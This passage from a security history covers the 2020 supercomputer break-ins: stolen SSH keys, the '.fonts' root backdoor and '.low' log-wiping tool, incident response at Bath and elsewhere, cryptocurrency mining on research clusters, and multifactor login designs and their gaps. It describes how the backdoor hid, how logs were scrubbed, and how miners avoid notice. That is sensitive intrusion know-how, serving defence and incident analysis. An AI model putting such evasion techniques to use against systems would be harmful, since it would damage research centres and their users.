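LRZ came to a similar view of its own break-in, which it attributed to two circumstances in a statement of 21 May, quoted in Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*. Intruders had compromised accounts on external systems where the users' private keys had empty passphrases, and an error in LRZ's software let someone who had logged in normally obtain administrator rights. LRZ could repair the software, but it had no control over the external systems. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview on the center's website, its director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said that the intruders jumped from local computers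 to the supercomputer "and then on from centre to centre", and that the international cooperation open science depends on had made this possible.

LRZ said it had found no evidence that anyone had read or changed regular users' data. The list from Karlsruhe shows that intruders elsewhere did read users' files, at least those that might hold credentials. LRZ may have been referring to research data.

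The intruders connected from networks in Kraków and China that they had presumably also broken into. In mid-May Terboven (2020), an HPC specialist at RWTH Aachen, wrote to colleagues that the centers that had escaped so far seemed to be those that restricted SSH to a few source networks. His own center had escaped, and he recommended that others restrict SSH or require a VPN connection first. Such a restriction would have blocked a direct login from Shanghai with a stolen key but, as the San Diego case suggests, not one that came through a permitted partner center. Terboven was comparing a handful of centers after a few days, and some may have escaped only because none of their users had left a key where the intruders could find it.

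### The files .fonts and .low

The best public description of the intruders' tools came from Robert Helling, a physicist in Munich who had an ordinary account on a university server. After reading that other sites had found suspicious files, he looked in `/etc/fonts`, a directory for font settings, and found two files that did not belong there, `.fonts` and `.low`. Normal directory listings in Linux omit names that begin with a dot. The `.fonts` file belonged to root and had the SUID mark.

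Helling first ran `strings`, a program that prints any readable text in a file, and found nothing interesting. He then used Ghidra, a tool released by the US National Security Agency that turns a compiled program back into approximate source code. He found that `.fonts` contained only one important function, which sets the program's user and group IDs to zero, the ID for root, and starts another program.

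The name of that program was disguised with XOR, an operation on the bits of two numbers that restores the original when repeated with the same key. The key for each letter was 97 plus its position in the name, counting from zero. The first stored byte is 78, and 78 XOR 97 is 47, the code for a slash. The nine decoded bytes spell `/bin/bash`, the standard Linux command shell. Anyone with an account on the machine who typed the file's full name got a shell with root's rights. Once the file was in place, the intruders no longer needed the flaw that had first made them root, so patching it would not have locked them out.

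The second file, `.low`, removed traces from logs. It contained the disguised names of sixteen log files, including the different names used on Red Hat, SUSE and Debian systems. With one option, the program takes a username and a second term, presumably the address the intruder came from, and goes through all sixteen files. It also looks up the user's ID number and searches the audit logs for it. One of the sixteen files is `lastlog`, which Linux uses to show when a user last logged in. Some Stanford users had noticed the 2004 intruder this way. But `.low` edits only the files on its own machine, so a center that sent copies of its logs to another server, as San Diego did in 2004, would still have had those copies.

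Both files were dated 5 April 2018, more than two years before anyone found them and long before the period Karlsruhe gives. Helling pointed out that root can set any date but could not see why an intruder would want an old one. In his listing, the genuine settings file in the same directory has the same date, so the intruder may have copied that date to make the new files look like part of the original installation. Backups could have settled the question, but Helling was an ordinary user and had no access to them. Kaiserslautern told administrators to check each file's change time, which Linux updates whenever someone alters the file's contents or properties and which the usual commands cannot set. It also named a second hiding place, `/etc/alsa/.catalog`.

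Helling thought the tools were unsubtle, since the backdoor was left in plain sight, but they were still hard to search for automatically. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) cites another researcher's finding that the intruders compiled the programs on each victim's machine, so copies at different sites often had different checksums. Cado listed six versions of the first program and eight of the second. Detection rules therefore looked for short byte sequences that were the same across copies. The file name was an easier sign of the intrusion. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, told his team to disregard the checksums, since nobody has a legitimate use for an SUID file called `.fonts`.

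### The University of Bath, 11 to 22 May

Davenport has published the log of his response, with times to the minute. At 23:23 on Monday, 11 May, the manager of Balena, Bath's cluster, who was on paternity leave, forwarded the system administrator an email about "issues" with ARCHER. Davenport thought the email's subject line was weak. The cluster had no written plan for security incidents, and no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic.

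On Tuesday afternoon the system administrator, the IT security manager and a research software engineer formed a team and asked Davenport to lead it. At 16:16 they found that one account had onward access to Balena, presumably because a Bath researcher also used a center the intruders controlled. They notified the incident response team for British universities. At 18:04 the system administrator reported no current sign that anyone had gained root access, but advised blocking outgoing connections so that an intruder could not use Balena to reach other sites. Davenport agreed three minutes later.

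Late that evening he approved a report that intruders had entered both Balena and the university's general Linux service. The security manager believed the Linux service was safe, and it was up to date. The report was sent the next morning but did not arrive, and Davenport discovered that the email system was classifying messages about the incident as spam.

At 14:40 on Wednesday the system administrator came to believe that intruders had compromised Balena, and the security manager agreed 27 minutes later. By 15:27 users had an email saying the cluster was offline, about 40 hours after the first warning and a little more than 21 hours after the administrator had reported no sign of a root compromise. A regional center's description of `.fonts` and `.low` did not reach Bath until 23:58 that night. If the team had known those two names on Tuesday, it could have searched for them in seconds.

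The hardest decision was whether to reset everyone's password. Bath uses single sign-on, so the password for Balena also opened a user's email and the university's teaching systems. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 account holders choose a new one. But the university's first online examinations were due to begin on Monday, 18 May, and students locked out of their accounts could have missed them. Davenport instead required new passwords only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May. The 200 students with Balena accounts had no examinations in the first week.

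He assumed that the intruders had not moved from Balena into the rest of the university. There was no evidence that they had installed a program to record passwords, but Davenport's team noted that it is hard to prove they had not. The starting date of 3 May was also an assumption, and Karlsruhe traced intrusions at other centers back to the previous November. In his review, Davenport lists the team's unclear definition of affected users as a possible weakness.

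Restoring the machine was also difficult. Balena ran Scientific Linux 6.9, and the company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. The system administrator spent days trying to rebuild it with version 6.10 but ran into trouble with the parallel file system, which came from a different supplier. On 20 May the team noted that nobody knew how the intruders had gained root access, so the newer version might contain the same flaw. They chose an updated 6.9, and Balena returned to service at 15:19 on Friday, 22 May, almost exactly nine days after it had closed. Davenport told the university's head of research that there was evidence of "preparatory work by the hackers", but no evidence either way about whether they had taken anything.

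### Coming back

ARCHER reopened on 21 May, after ten days. Users now needed a password and a key protected by a passphrase, and they could not reuse old passwords or keys. Edinburgh could enforce the password but not the passphrase, because a center cannot check whether a user's key has one.

Other centers took longer. LRZ's machines kept running jobs, but users still could not log in on 1 June. The center planned to readmit them within days, with new passwords and keys, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., when staff could watch more closely. It coordinated the date with the investigating police and prosecutors. Karlsruhe's two systems came back in mid-June after about a month, according to *IT Security Incident* (Buchmüller and Raffeiner, 2020). Duisburg-Essen had the longest outage. Its supercomputer, magnitUDE, returned in September, and then only for restricted use, according to the University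 of Duisburg-Essen's *IT security* (2020).

Some of the difference comes from how much each center rebuilt. Karlsruhe reinstalled its systems completely, reset every password, including those of administrators, and disabled all existing SSH keys. It accepted no keys during the first phase after reopening, so scientists could no longer run programs that submitted jobs automatically. Karlsruhe later removed this severe restriction with a new login system.

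Karlsruhe also mounted file systems with an option that makes Linux ignore the SUID mark. This stops a backdoor like `.fonts` from working on a disk that holds users' files. The option cannot be used on the operating system's disk, where `/etc/fonts` normally is, because programs such as `sudo` need the mark to work. A program that searched for unexpected SUID files was the better defense against this backdoor.

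The centers disagreed about SSH agent forwarding, which an intruder with root access can misuse. Karlsruhe turned it off, but in Linköping, Engström recommended it to users who had to connect from one cluster to another, because it keeps private keys off the clusters.

### Which flaw made them root?

The flaw the press names most often is CVE-2019-15666, a Linux kernel flaw listed under that number in a public catalogue. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* attributes the finding to an analysis by Chris Doman, Cado's co-founder. Cado's post mentions the flaw only when quoting an anonymous comment on Slashdot, a technology discussion site. The commenter, who claimed to work in British supercomputing, wrote that the intruders were using one or more methods, "possibly CVE-2019-15666".

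The malware samples could not have confirmed this. The program `.fonts` gives its user root access only because someone who already had root installed it and set its SUID bit, so it contains no trace of how that person got it.

Karlsruhe had better evidence. Buchmüller reported that investigators had found two programs for gaining root access, on two different HPC systems. Both seemed to be based on published demonstration code, one for CVE-2018-9568 and the other for a flaw from 2017. The second CVE number is missing a digit on her slide, but CVE-2017-8890, a flaw in the kernel's networking code, would fit. She concluded that the attackers seemed to keep an up-to-date collection of exploits.

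Davenport thinks the flaw was a zero-day, though he wrote in his June 2026 slides that the unclassified community "still doesn't know what the hack was". These accounts can all be true, since a group with a collection of exploits would use whichever one worked on a given machine. The case for a zero-day at Bath is thin. The team could not identify the flaw, so a fix may already have existed, and Balena normally received updates only once a year. An exploit for a flaw from 2017 or 2018 might have worked on many such clusters.

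### Germany or Britain first?

ARCHER gave the first public notice of an attack, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, so early news stories started with Britain. But Davenport wrote on 19 May that there was "strong evidence" of the attack in Germany before it reached the UK, probably through ARCHER. Defense Mirror also reports that attacks had been going on since January, and ARCHER acted on a warning that originated at Jülich.

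German centers were therefore probably breached before British ones, but the attacks may have started elsewhere. Karlsruhe gives dates for Europe as a whole and does not name the first center. The intruders also had access to machines in Poland and China, and nobody knows whose credentials they stole first.

### What did they want?

Two days after the ZDNet story appeared, a University of Edinburgh spokesman said that reports linking the ARCHER incident to cryptocurrency mining "are incorrect". The Block added a correction to *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) on 21 May. By then TechRadar and ITPro had also reported mining as fact. Engström repeated the claim to Swedish users on 26 May.

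The reports of cryptocurrency mining had a real basis. The incident response team of EGI, a federation of European computing centers for research, had described mining on academic machines that same week. Cado connected this mining to the intrusions that used the files `.fonts` and `.low`, because the attackers had logged in from the same machine in Kraków in both cases. Cado also found that a server used for the mining and another used in both sets of attacks had each had the same security certificate at some time. These findings suggest a link, but ESET could not establish one. EGI (2020) later wrote only that mining malware had affected the targeted computers "in some instances".

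Karlsruhe's findings are the strongest evidence against mining as the general aim. On most systems investigators found the backdoor but no mining program. Intruders who wanted processor time would probably not have held root access for weeks or months without using it. Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and said his staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. The power argument is weaker for a busy supercomputer, where a miner would mostly take processor time from other jobs and power use might hardly change.

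Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage for something else. This could explain the cases in which investigators found miners, but most centers had none.

Another theory was that the intruders were spying on coronavirus research. The FBI had warned that week about Chinese attacks on such research, and two of the networks the intruders used were in China. Kranzlmüller doubted this theory because LRZ had no major coronavirus projects at the beginning of the year, when the first attacks took place. The algorithms and data were also so specialized that outsiders could hardly use them, and scientists would publish the results anyway. He saw no evidence that China was responsible. A login from a university in Shanghai shows only the last machine the intruder connected through. The intruder who logged in from the university in Bremen in 1986, for example, was not someone at that university.

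The evidence best fits intruders who were collecting access. They took credentials, erased their traces and left a way back in, and they do not seem to have used the supercomputers for much else. The centers could not tell whether the intruders meant to sell that access, keep it for a later attack or see how far they could get.

No later investigation has publicly identified the attackers. RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (January 2023) still referred to "unknown perpetrators". Davenport's June 2026 account names no suspect either, though his reference to the unclassified community leaves open whether government agencies know more.

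## Cryptocurrency mining on stolen supercomputer time

The intruders described so far mostly collected logins and made little use of the processors they controlled, although someone mined cryptocurrency on academic computers in the spring of 2020. But the best-documented cases of mining on research machines involve people who already had access and wanted free computing time.

### Why thieves mine Monero

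Cryptocurrency miners compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to a public ledger. A miner's computer combines the block with a trial number, runs the result through a one-way function and checks whether the output falls below a set threshold. If not, it tries another number. The first miner to find a number that works receives newly issued coins. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's expected income is proportional to the number of guesses per second. A single machine might take years to succeed, so most miners join a pool, a server that divides the guessing among many machines and shares out the coins.

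Mining needs very little of what makes a supercomputer expensive. It needs no input data or fast network between nodes, and it produces only a few bytes of results. If an intruder loses half of the nodes, the rest keep earning at the same rate. The intruder does not need root access, because any account that can run programs can run a miner.

The choice of coin matters, though, because ordinary processors can no longer compete at mining bitcoin. Its function is so simple that manufacturers sell chips that compute nothing else. Monero's developers chose a function that runs well on ordinary processors, the kind most clusters have. ENISA (2020), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives this as one of two reasons why Monero was the most popular coin in 2019 for cryptojacking, or mining on other people's machines without permission. The other is that Monero hides its transactions, while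 anyone can follow a bitcoin from one address to the next on the public ledger. Jisc, which runs the British academic network, made the same points to its members in *Monero mining trends and electricity consumption, what it pays to know* (2018).

ENISA also observes that cryptojacking rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices. Early figures for March 2020 showed 30 percent more cryptojacking than a year earlier.

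### The two incidents in EGI's advisory

On Friday, 15 May 2020, at the end of the week in which most of the European centers closed, EGI's incident response team published an advisory about two security incidents affecting academic data centers. The team wrote that the incidents "may or may not be correlated", according to SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers*. Accounts differ on whether both involved mining. Cado Security places the mining in one incident and the `.fonts` and `.low` files in the other, while Infosecurity Magazine describes both as attacks for "CPU mining". Readers of the Infosecurity Magazine account could easily have concluded that every center with a backdoor also had a miner.

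The intruders gave the compromised machines, or hosts, different jobs, which CloudSEK's *Malicious crypto miners compromise academic data centers* (2020) lists:

- Mining hosts ran a hidden program that mined Monero.
- Monero proxy hosts passed the miners' traffic on to other proxies and finally to the mining server.
- SOCKS proxy hosts ran microSOCKS, a small program that relays any kind of connection. The intruders often reached these hosts through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from.
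- Tunnel hosts forwarded connections to machines with private addresses, which nobody can reach directly from the internet.

This arrangement works well in a computing center because compute nodes usually have private addresses. The tunnel rule CloudSEK describes changes the destination of incoming packets inside the Linux kernel. Only root can set such a rule, so the intruders must have had root access on those machines. The chain of proxies hid the mining server behind other victims' machines, much as Kobalos could hide its operators.

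Administrators can block the addresses of well-known public pools, but Cado found that the mining machines reported to a server that was not a public pool and that the attackers probably ran themselves, which made the connection hard to recognize. Cado linked this server to the backdoor attacks through a security certificate that had also been on eight other servers at some time. One belonged to a supercomputer cluster at a well-known American university, which Cado contacted because intruders might have been there too.

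The Chinese networks in the backdoor incident were Shanghai Jiaotong University's network and the China Science and Technology Network; the third source of logins was the university in Kraków. In one case, CryptoSlate reports, the intruders set the miner to run only at night, presumably so that nobody would notice. A miner that runs eight hours a night earns a third of what it could earn around the clock, so the intruders gave up much of their income to stay hidden. Running only at night hides a miner better on a login node, where users notice a slow machine during the day, than on the compute nodes of a busy cluster, which are as full at midnight as at noon.

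Nobody has published how many machines mined or how much the intruders earned. CryptoSlate noted that none of the universities had confirmed finding a miner, and on 20 May EGI stated that it had no evidence of attacks on its own federation's data centers. The evidence for mining comes from EGI's team and from the server that Cado examined, and neither EGI's team nor Cado named a victim that confirmed it. Even if mining took place, most of the evidence from the affected centers suggests that the backdoors were not there for that purpose.

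EGI's team had already been dealing with a less conspicuous kind of intrusion. *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security* (Brillault, 2020), a set of slides from 23 April, listed a doctored copy of OpenSSH on academic systems under a case number from February.

### Researchers and contractors who mined

According to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, employees were usually responsible for earlier mining on supercomputers, and outside hackers first did it in 2020. Official records support the first claim. The second is hard to check because a center that found and removed mining software had no duty to tell anyone.

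The inspector general's office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) investigated a researcher who had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities (NSF OIG, 2014). He used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-funded computer time to produce bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He claimed that he had been running tests, but neither university had authorized any. Both universities noted that he had connected remotely and might have tried to hide what he was doing. For example, he had reached one machine through a mirror site in Europe, which would have made his connection appear to come from there.

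The foundation suspended him from funding by any federal agency. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) reports that investigators did not find enough evidence of criminal intent. They recommended that the foundation exclude him from funding for three years, recover the cost of the computer time, and treat the bitcoin as income from the grant.

Harvard had a smaller case in February 2014, when someone at the university mined dogecoin on the Odyssey research cluster. James Cuff, who ran research computing, told users by email that the operation had consumed "significant resources" for a mining contest and that the person had permanently lost access to all research computing. Harvard did not publish how many resources it used. Dogecoins were then worth about an eighth of a cent each, and a postdoctoral fellow who invested in them told The Harvard Crimson that several days of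 mining might have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars (*Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*).

In January 2018 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor for data archiving and software support, and he soon began to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputers. CSIRO noticed a serious loss of performance and called the police, who searched his home in March. He pleaded guilty in February 2020 and that September received a 15-month sentence, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020).

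iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* gives the details from the hearing. The contractor had installed and run 2,903 scripts on two machines, along with the mining program Claymore Dual Miner. In just over a month he mined 9,422 Australian dollars' worth of Ethereum and Monero. CSIRO put its own loss at 76,668 Australian dollars. The magistrate found no permanent damage, but the mining had slowed machines that the Australian navy and a heart research institute also used.

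### What a stolen hour is worth

The American researcher's bitcoin was worth 5.3 to 6.7 percent as much as the computer time he used, so each dollar he made cost the public at least $15. The Australian contractor's figure was about 12 percent. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the institutions may have priced their machines differently. Coin prices were also near a record high in early 2018.

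Neither man could have made money on a machine he paid for. The price of supercomputer time includes staff and hardware, which cost the same whether the machine is busy or idle. But even an owner who counted only electricity would have lost money in the American case if power made up more than about 7 percent of the price. A thief doesn't pay for the electricity, and Trend Micro, a security company, calls mining at someone else's expense "a license to print money". It adds that criminals need many machines, since each ordinary computer earns little. On a cluster, one stolen login may be enough to start a miner on hundreds of nodes.

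The government later auctioned the bitcoin, and NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records that almost $820,000 went back to the foundation, more than five times the $150,000 value of the stolen computer time. The return was this high because bitcoin's price had risen by a factor of 80 to 100 since the investigators first valued the coins. Buying bitcoin would have been a much better investment than mining it, since $150,000 spent at the original price would have grown to at least $12 million.

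A center can also lose far more computing time than the miner uses. Many simulations divide a problem among nodes that exchange results after every step, so all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose that a simulation uses 100 nodes and a miner takes half the processor time on one of them. In the worst case, the whole simulation runs at half speed, and the center loses the equivalent of 50 nodes' work. Programs that run independently on each node lose much less. After a 2019 attack on the Japanese optics manufacturer Hoya, CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, wrote that miners had left some companies unable to operate for days or even weeks.

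### How administrators notice a miner

Mining earns money only while it keeps processors busy, and computing centers already measure processor load. The scheduler records which nodes have a job, so full load on a node without one is a warning sign. High power use on a node that should be idle can be another.

A miner that runs as an ordinary job doesn't stand out in this way, because the scheduler expects the node to be busy. But the job accounting shows whose account started it, on how many nodes and for how long, so staff can ask a researcher why her group's allocation is running out in the middle of a quiet month. Staff can also look for programs that keep every processor busy for days, hardly communicate with other nodes and write almost no files, which is unusual at a center where people run simulations. Some legitimate programs behave similarly, such as searches through large sets of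 random numbers, so this pattern is a reason to ask the user about the job but doesn't prove that it is mining.

The miner also has to stay connected to its pool, which sends it new work whenever someone completes a block, about every two minutes on Monero's network. The traffic is small but persistent, and compute nodes at most centers have little reason to contact the internet. If a center blocks outgoing connections from its compute nodes, an intruder has to relay the traffic through a login node or a similar machine, where staff are more likely to notice it.

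Hiding a miner's process doesn't hide the load it puts on the processors. CERN's *Incident Report* (2024) describes an investigation in which an administrator asked for help because a computing node had an unusually high load. A rootkit kept the miner out of the list of running programs, and some miners ran only when no user was logged in, but the processors were still busy. The intruders had also been recording SSH passwords, and without the mining this might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

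Someone who only collects credentials leaves much less to notice than a miner does. Copying the SSH files of 400 users takes seconds and moves a few megabytes, and the intruder has no reason to come back until he wants more. A miner can reduce the risk by using only 5 percent of each processor, for example, but his income falls in proportion. The intruders of 2020 who took keys and left a backdoor appear to have stayed for weeks or months before any center raised the alarm, whereas police came to the Australian contractor's home within about two months of his being hired.

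The known cases probably overstate how often intruders mine cryptocurrency, because those who do are easier to catch. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* compares a miner to a canary in a coal mine, since other groups can use the same way in for something worse. A center that deletes a miner and returns the node to service may leave behind a stolen password that still works, a planted key, or another intruder who used the same flaw but did not mine. The same applies to the AI clusters where intruders have since mined after getting in through exposed software.

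## Multifactor login at academic centers after the thefts

Most of the outside intruders in these cases used someone else's valid login. One-time codes make a stolen password much less useful, but after the 2004 break-ins San Diego gave code-generating tokens only to its administrators. Singer thought the hardware and support work would be too expensive for several thousand users. Smartphones have since removed most of the hardware cost, but centers still have to support users and deal with scripts that log in when nobody is there to type a code.

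The usual login code comes from a phone app. When a user sets it up, the phone and the center's server store the same secret number. To make a code, the phone counts the 30-second periods since the start of 1970, runs the count and the secret through a one-way function, and reduces the result to six digits. The server does the same calculation and checks that the codes match. As Ezell (2012) explains in *A Framework for Federated Two-Factor Authentication*, a thief who records a login cannot replay it if the server accepts each code only once.

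### A home-built system in Texas

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin assumed in its planning that about 5 percent of its user accounts were usually compromised because of what users had done elsewhere. Slides by TACC (2016) describe how it came to build its own multifactor authentication (MFA). TACC had partnered with a company called Toopher to cover all users, but the partnership ended after another firm acquired Toopher. Staff then evaluated four commercial suppliers and found them all "cost prohibitive". Commercial suppliers often charge per user, which suits companies better than research centers, where many account holders seldom log in. At an illustrative price of three dollars per user per month, 10,000 accounts would cost $360,000 a year.

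The center used LinOTP, an open-source server that checks one-time codes, and wrote its own apps for Apple and Android phones. It also offered codes by text message. The apps and text messages were free to users, and those who wanted a hardware token paid a modest fee. Administrators kept a commercial token for root access. *Securing HPC* (Proctor, Storm and colleagues, 2017) describes how the center introduced multifactor login in phases on production systems with more than 10,000 accounts and released the software for other centers to use.

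### Keys that last a day

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) is part of Berkeley Lab, where Stoll watched an intruder in 1986. NERSC took about a year to move from voluntary to compulsory multifactor authentication (MFA). In January 2018, users could turn the second factor on and easily turn it off again, according to NERSC's slides *Multi-factor Authentication* (2018). By September, NERSC had a stricter setting that users could leave only with its authorization. It began requiring MFA for everyone in January 2019 (NERSC, 2019).

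NERSC staff had heard several talks by centers that had already adopted multifactor login. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us about Changing Infrastructure* (Singer, Canon and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of those talks covered the more difficult challenges, which were largely social. The slides NERSC showed users in November 2018 are by an Abe Singer, who may be the San Diego researcher of the same name.

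Entering a code for every connection is tedious for someone who opens ten sessions a day, so the center built a service called sshproxy. The user runs a small program on a laptop and enters a password and a code. The service creates a key pair and a certificate, which the program saves on the laptop. The certificate is a statement that the public key belongs to this user until a certain time. It is signed with a key that only the center holds. Login nodes accept any certificate with a valid signature, so the user doesn't need to install the public key anywhere. The certificate expires after 24 hours by default, and until then the user can log in without entering the password or a code again.

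*Using sshproxy* (Yang, 2019) told users that NERSC no longer allowed the older method of making their own keys, which never expired. Centers had relied on users to protect their keys with passphrases, but a center can set a key's lifetime itself. A one-day key copied at a random moment works for another twelve hours on average. If the outside centers whose keys the Fugaku intruders took had issued one-day keys, every stolen key would have stopped working within a day, whether or not its owner read RIKEN's warning.

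The service also improves shared accounts. According to NERSC's current user guide, *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, each group member requests a key for the group's account with their own password and code. Members don't have to share a password, and the center can presumably tell who requested each key.

However, the sample settings in the guide turn on SSH agent forwarding. Yang suggests forwarding for users who need their own permanent key to reach a service such as GitHub from the supercomputer. The 24-hour limit does not apply to that key, so an intruder with root on the supercomputer could use it whenever the owner was connected.

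### May 2020: no keys or no passwords

When the attacks became known in May 2020, two German centers chose opposite emergency rules for logging in. Karlsruhe disabled all SSH keys, reset every password and, when it reopened in mid-June, let users log in only with a password. Göttingen's computing center, GWDG, stopped accepting passwords on its login servers at about 7 p.m. on 15 May and required a key pair, according to its *Disabling of SSH Login with Password on Login Servers* (2020).

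Karlsruhe's rule made every stolen key useless for logging in there, and stolen keys were the intruders' best-documented way in. But a user who typed one of the new passwords on a laptop the intruders still controlled would have given it to them, as happened at Linköping in 2004. Karlsruhe knew the intruders had broken into some laptops. The rule also locked out every program that logged in automatically.

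Göttingen's rule stopped thieves from logging in with passwords they had recorded with an altered SSH program, and scripts that used keys kept running. But the notice told existing key users that "nothing will change" for them, so a key copied earlier presumably still worked. The center urged users to set a passphrase but could not enforce this. Users registered new public keys through a web portal, and if the portal required only the account password, a thief who had that password could have registered his own key.

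Göttingen was reacting to attacks elsewhere and may have had no stolen keys to worry about. Karlsruhe's rule was safer for a center that intruders had entered.

Queen Mary University of London later required both a key and a password to log in. Staff install each new key and email the user afterwards, which would alert the user if a thief had submitted one. But the key and password stay the same from one login to the next, so an intruder who controls the machine where a user unlocks the key and types the password can copy both and use them for as long as they remain valid.

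### Karlsruhe's keys on request

By August 2020 Karlsruhe had replaced its emergency rule with a combination of codes and keys. It took six weeks to add the new functions to the web portal that universities in Baden-Württemberg already used to manage access to shared services. Smaller universities often had nobody to do this work.

Karlsruhe's servers ignore the `authorized_keys` files in users' home directories, so an intruder who adds his own key there, as the one at San Diego did, cannot log in with it. Users instead register their public keys in the portal, which enforces minimum standards for key type and length and sets an expiry date. When someone tries to log in with a key, the SSH server runs a small script that fetches that user's currently valid keys from the portal. OpenSSH already had a setting for such a script, so Karlsruhe, unlike some earlier systems, did not need a modified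 SSH program.

The portal distinguishes keys for people from keys for programs. A key for a person, which Karlsruhe calls an interactive key, can run any command. It lasts six months but is usually locked:

1. The user tries to log in. The portal leaves the key off its list, so the server refuses it.
2. The server asks for a one-time code and then for the user's password.
3. If both are correct, the portal adds all of the user's interactive keys to the list for one hour.

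KIT (2020) told users that they would have to enter a code at most once an hour. During that hour, further logins with a key need neither a code nor a password.

Programs cannot type codes, so command keys are always unlocked. But each key can run only one command, from one address or a small range of addresses, such as an institute's network. An administrator has to approve each key, and it expires after a month, so a workflow that runs all year would need about twelve registrations.

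These rules block some steps of the 2020 attacks and leave others open:

| What the intruders did in 2020 | Karlsruhe's rule | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in with keys that had no passphrase | An interactive key works for one hour after a two-factor login | Using a stolen key while its owner is working |
| Took password hashes, password databases and typed passwords | A password login also needs a one-time code | Relaying a code in the seconds after a user types it on a compromised machine |
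| Broke into servers that submit jobs automatically | A command key runs one command from a few addresses | Running that command from the compromised server |
| Became root through a software flaw | None of the login rules applies | Everything root can do on that machine |
| Searched users' files for keys to other centers | None of the login rules applies | Logging in wherever a key is enough |

The gap in the first row is larger than it looks. Buchmüller and colleagues mention no limit on the addresses from which an interactive key can be used. An intruder with a stolen copy could try it every ten minutes and get in soon after the owner next entered a code. Anyone who checked the logs would easily see the failed attempts.

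The gap in the third row depends on the approved command. A command that only copies results out is of little use to a thief, but one that submits any job script it is given lets him run whatever he likes as that user. The administrator's check therefore matters more than the expiry date.

Karlsruhe kept the secrets for the one-time codes on a separate LinOTP server, so that an intruder who took over a central login server would not get every credential. The portal is still an attractive target, because someone who controlled it could presumably add their own key to any user's list, and a login with a listed key needs no code.

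### Behind the login prompt

Users give a second factor only when they log in. An intruder with root on a login node can switch to any user's account there without logging in, and can type into sessions that are already open. The Fugaku intruders went from a public web page to the network that controls the machine, so requiring a code at the login node would not have stopped them.

An intruder with root access can also defeat the second factor if the center stores its secrets where the intruder can read them. DTU Physics' *Multi Factor Authentication (MFA) on Linux computers*, from the Technical University of Denmark, discusses a widely used Google module for Linux that keeps each user's secret in that user's home directory. Anyone who reads the file can generate the codes. HPC Wiki's *Two-Factor Authentication with OTP (Admin Guide)*, which describes a system set up in Cologne in 2020, puts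 all the secrets in one file that must be identical on every login node, and considers storing it on the parallel file system that holds the home directories. An intruder with root on a login node could read that file. If it were on the parallel file system, root on any node that mounts the file system would also be enough on many clusters. The intruder could then produce valid codes for every user until the center replaced all the secrets. When a separate server holds the secrets, as at Karlsruhe, the login node submits a code and gets back only whether it was valid.

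In her talk on the Karlsruhe system, Buchmüller described users who lost their only registered token, deleted the app or reset their phones. The center now urges everyone to register a second token or print a list of backup codes. Some users responded by registering two hardware keys, two phones and a list, and the server then rejected valid codes because staff had set its limits too low. NERSC allows four tokens. A guessed six-digit code has roughly four chances in a million of matching one of four tokens, so the extra tokens weaken security only slightly.

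Resetting a lost token is riskier. At NERSC, a user who has lost every token enters a username and password, receives a single-use code by email, and uses it to set up a new token. An intruder who has the password and can read the user's email could do the same. The intruder at San Diego in 2004 had copied Singer's inbox, so an attacker could realistically have both. A center could require a telephone call instead, but calls would take staff time, which was half of Singer's objection.

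### Programs that cannot type a code

The two large physics experiments ATLAS and CMS, at CERN near Geneva, send jobs to supercomputers automatically. Their American groups complain in *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) that requiring multifactor authentication for everyone works for researchers who type commands by hand but shuts out automated submission. Some centers have agreed to accept a key if the connection comes from a short list of addresses, and the blueprint counts the address as a second authentication factor. This stops a thief who copies the key to another machine, but not one who has taken over the submitting server, which has both the key and the right address.

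Other centers have different rules for SSH keys. NERSC reviews each request for a key that lasts longer than a day. The University of Florida is stricter. UF Research Computing told users that even automated scripts with keys would have to pass its second factor, which someone has to approve. At the Minnesota Supercomputing Institute, users can set up a key in place of the password and second factor, but only from the university's network, according to MSI's *SSH Keys*. This restriction keeps out outsiders but not an intruder who already controls a machine on campus, and in 2004 an intruder was using that university's network as his base.

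TACC has had exemptions too. UT Austin's undated page *About TACC Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* states that two data-transfer systems, Globus and iRODS, do not need the second factor. It directs people with automated work to project or community accounts, or advises them to reverse the workflow, so that a job on the supercomputer fetches its data from the outside server and no outside program needs a login to the supercomputer.

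Even a few exemptions can undo much of the benefit of one-time codes. In the earlier example, 400 users each had a 1 percent chance of having a login elsewhere that an intruder could use, which gave him about a 98 percent chance of getting into another system. If one-time codes protected all but eight of those users, and the eight were no more careless than the rest, his chance would fall to 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8 percent. But exemptions go to people who run unattended scripts, and their keys usually have no passphrase. If each of the eight had a 25 percent chance of leaving such a key within reach, the intruder's chance would be 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90 percent. A system like Karlsruhe's therefore depends heavily on its limits on commands and addresses.

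### Where the rollouts stand

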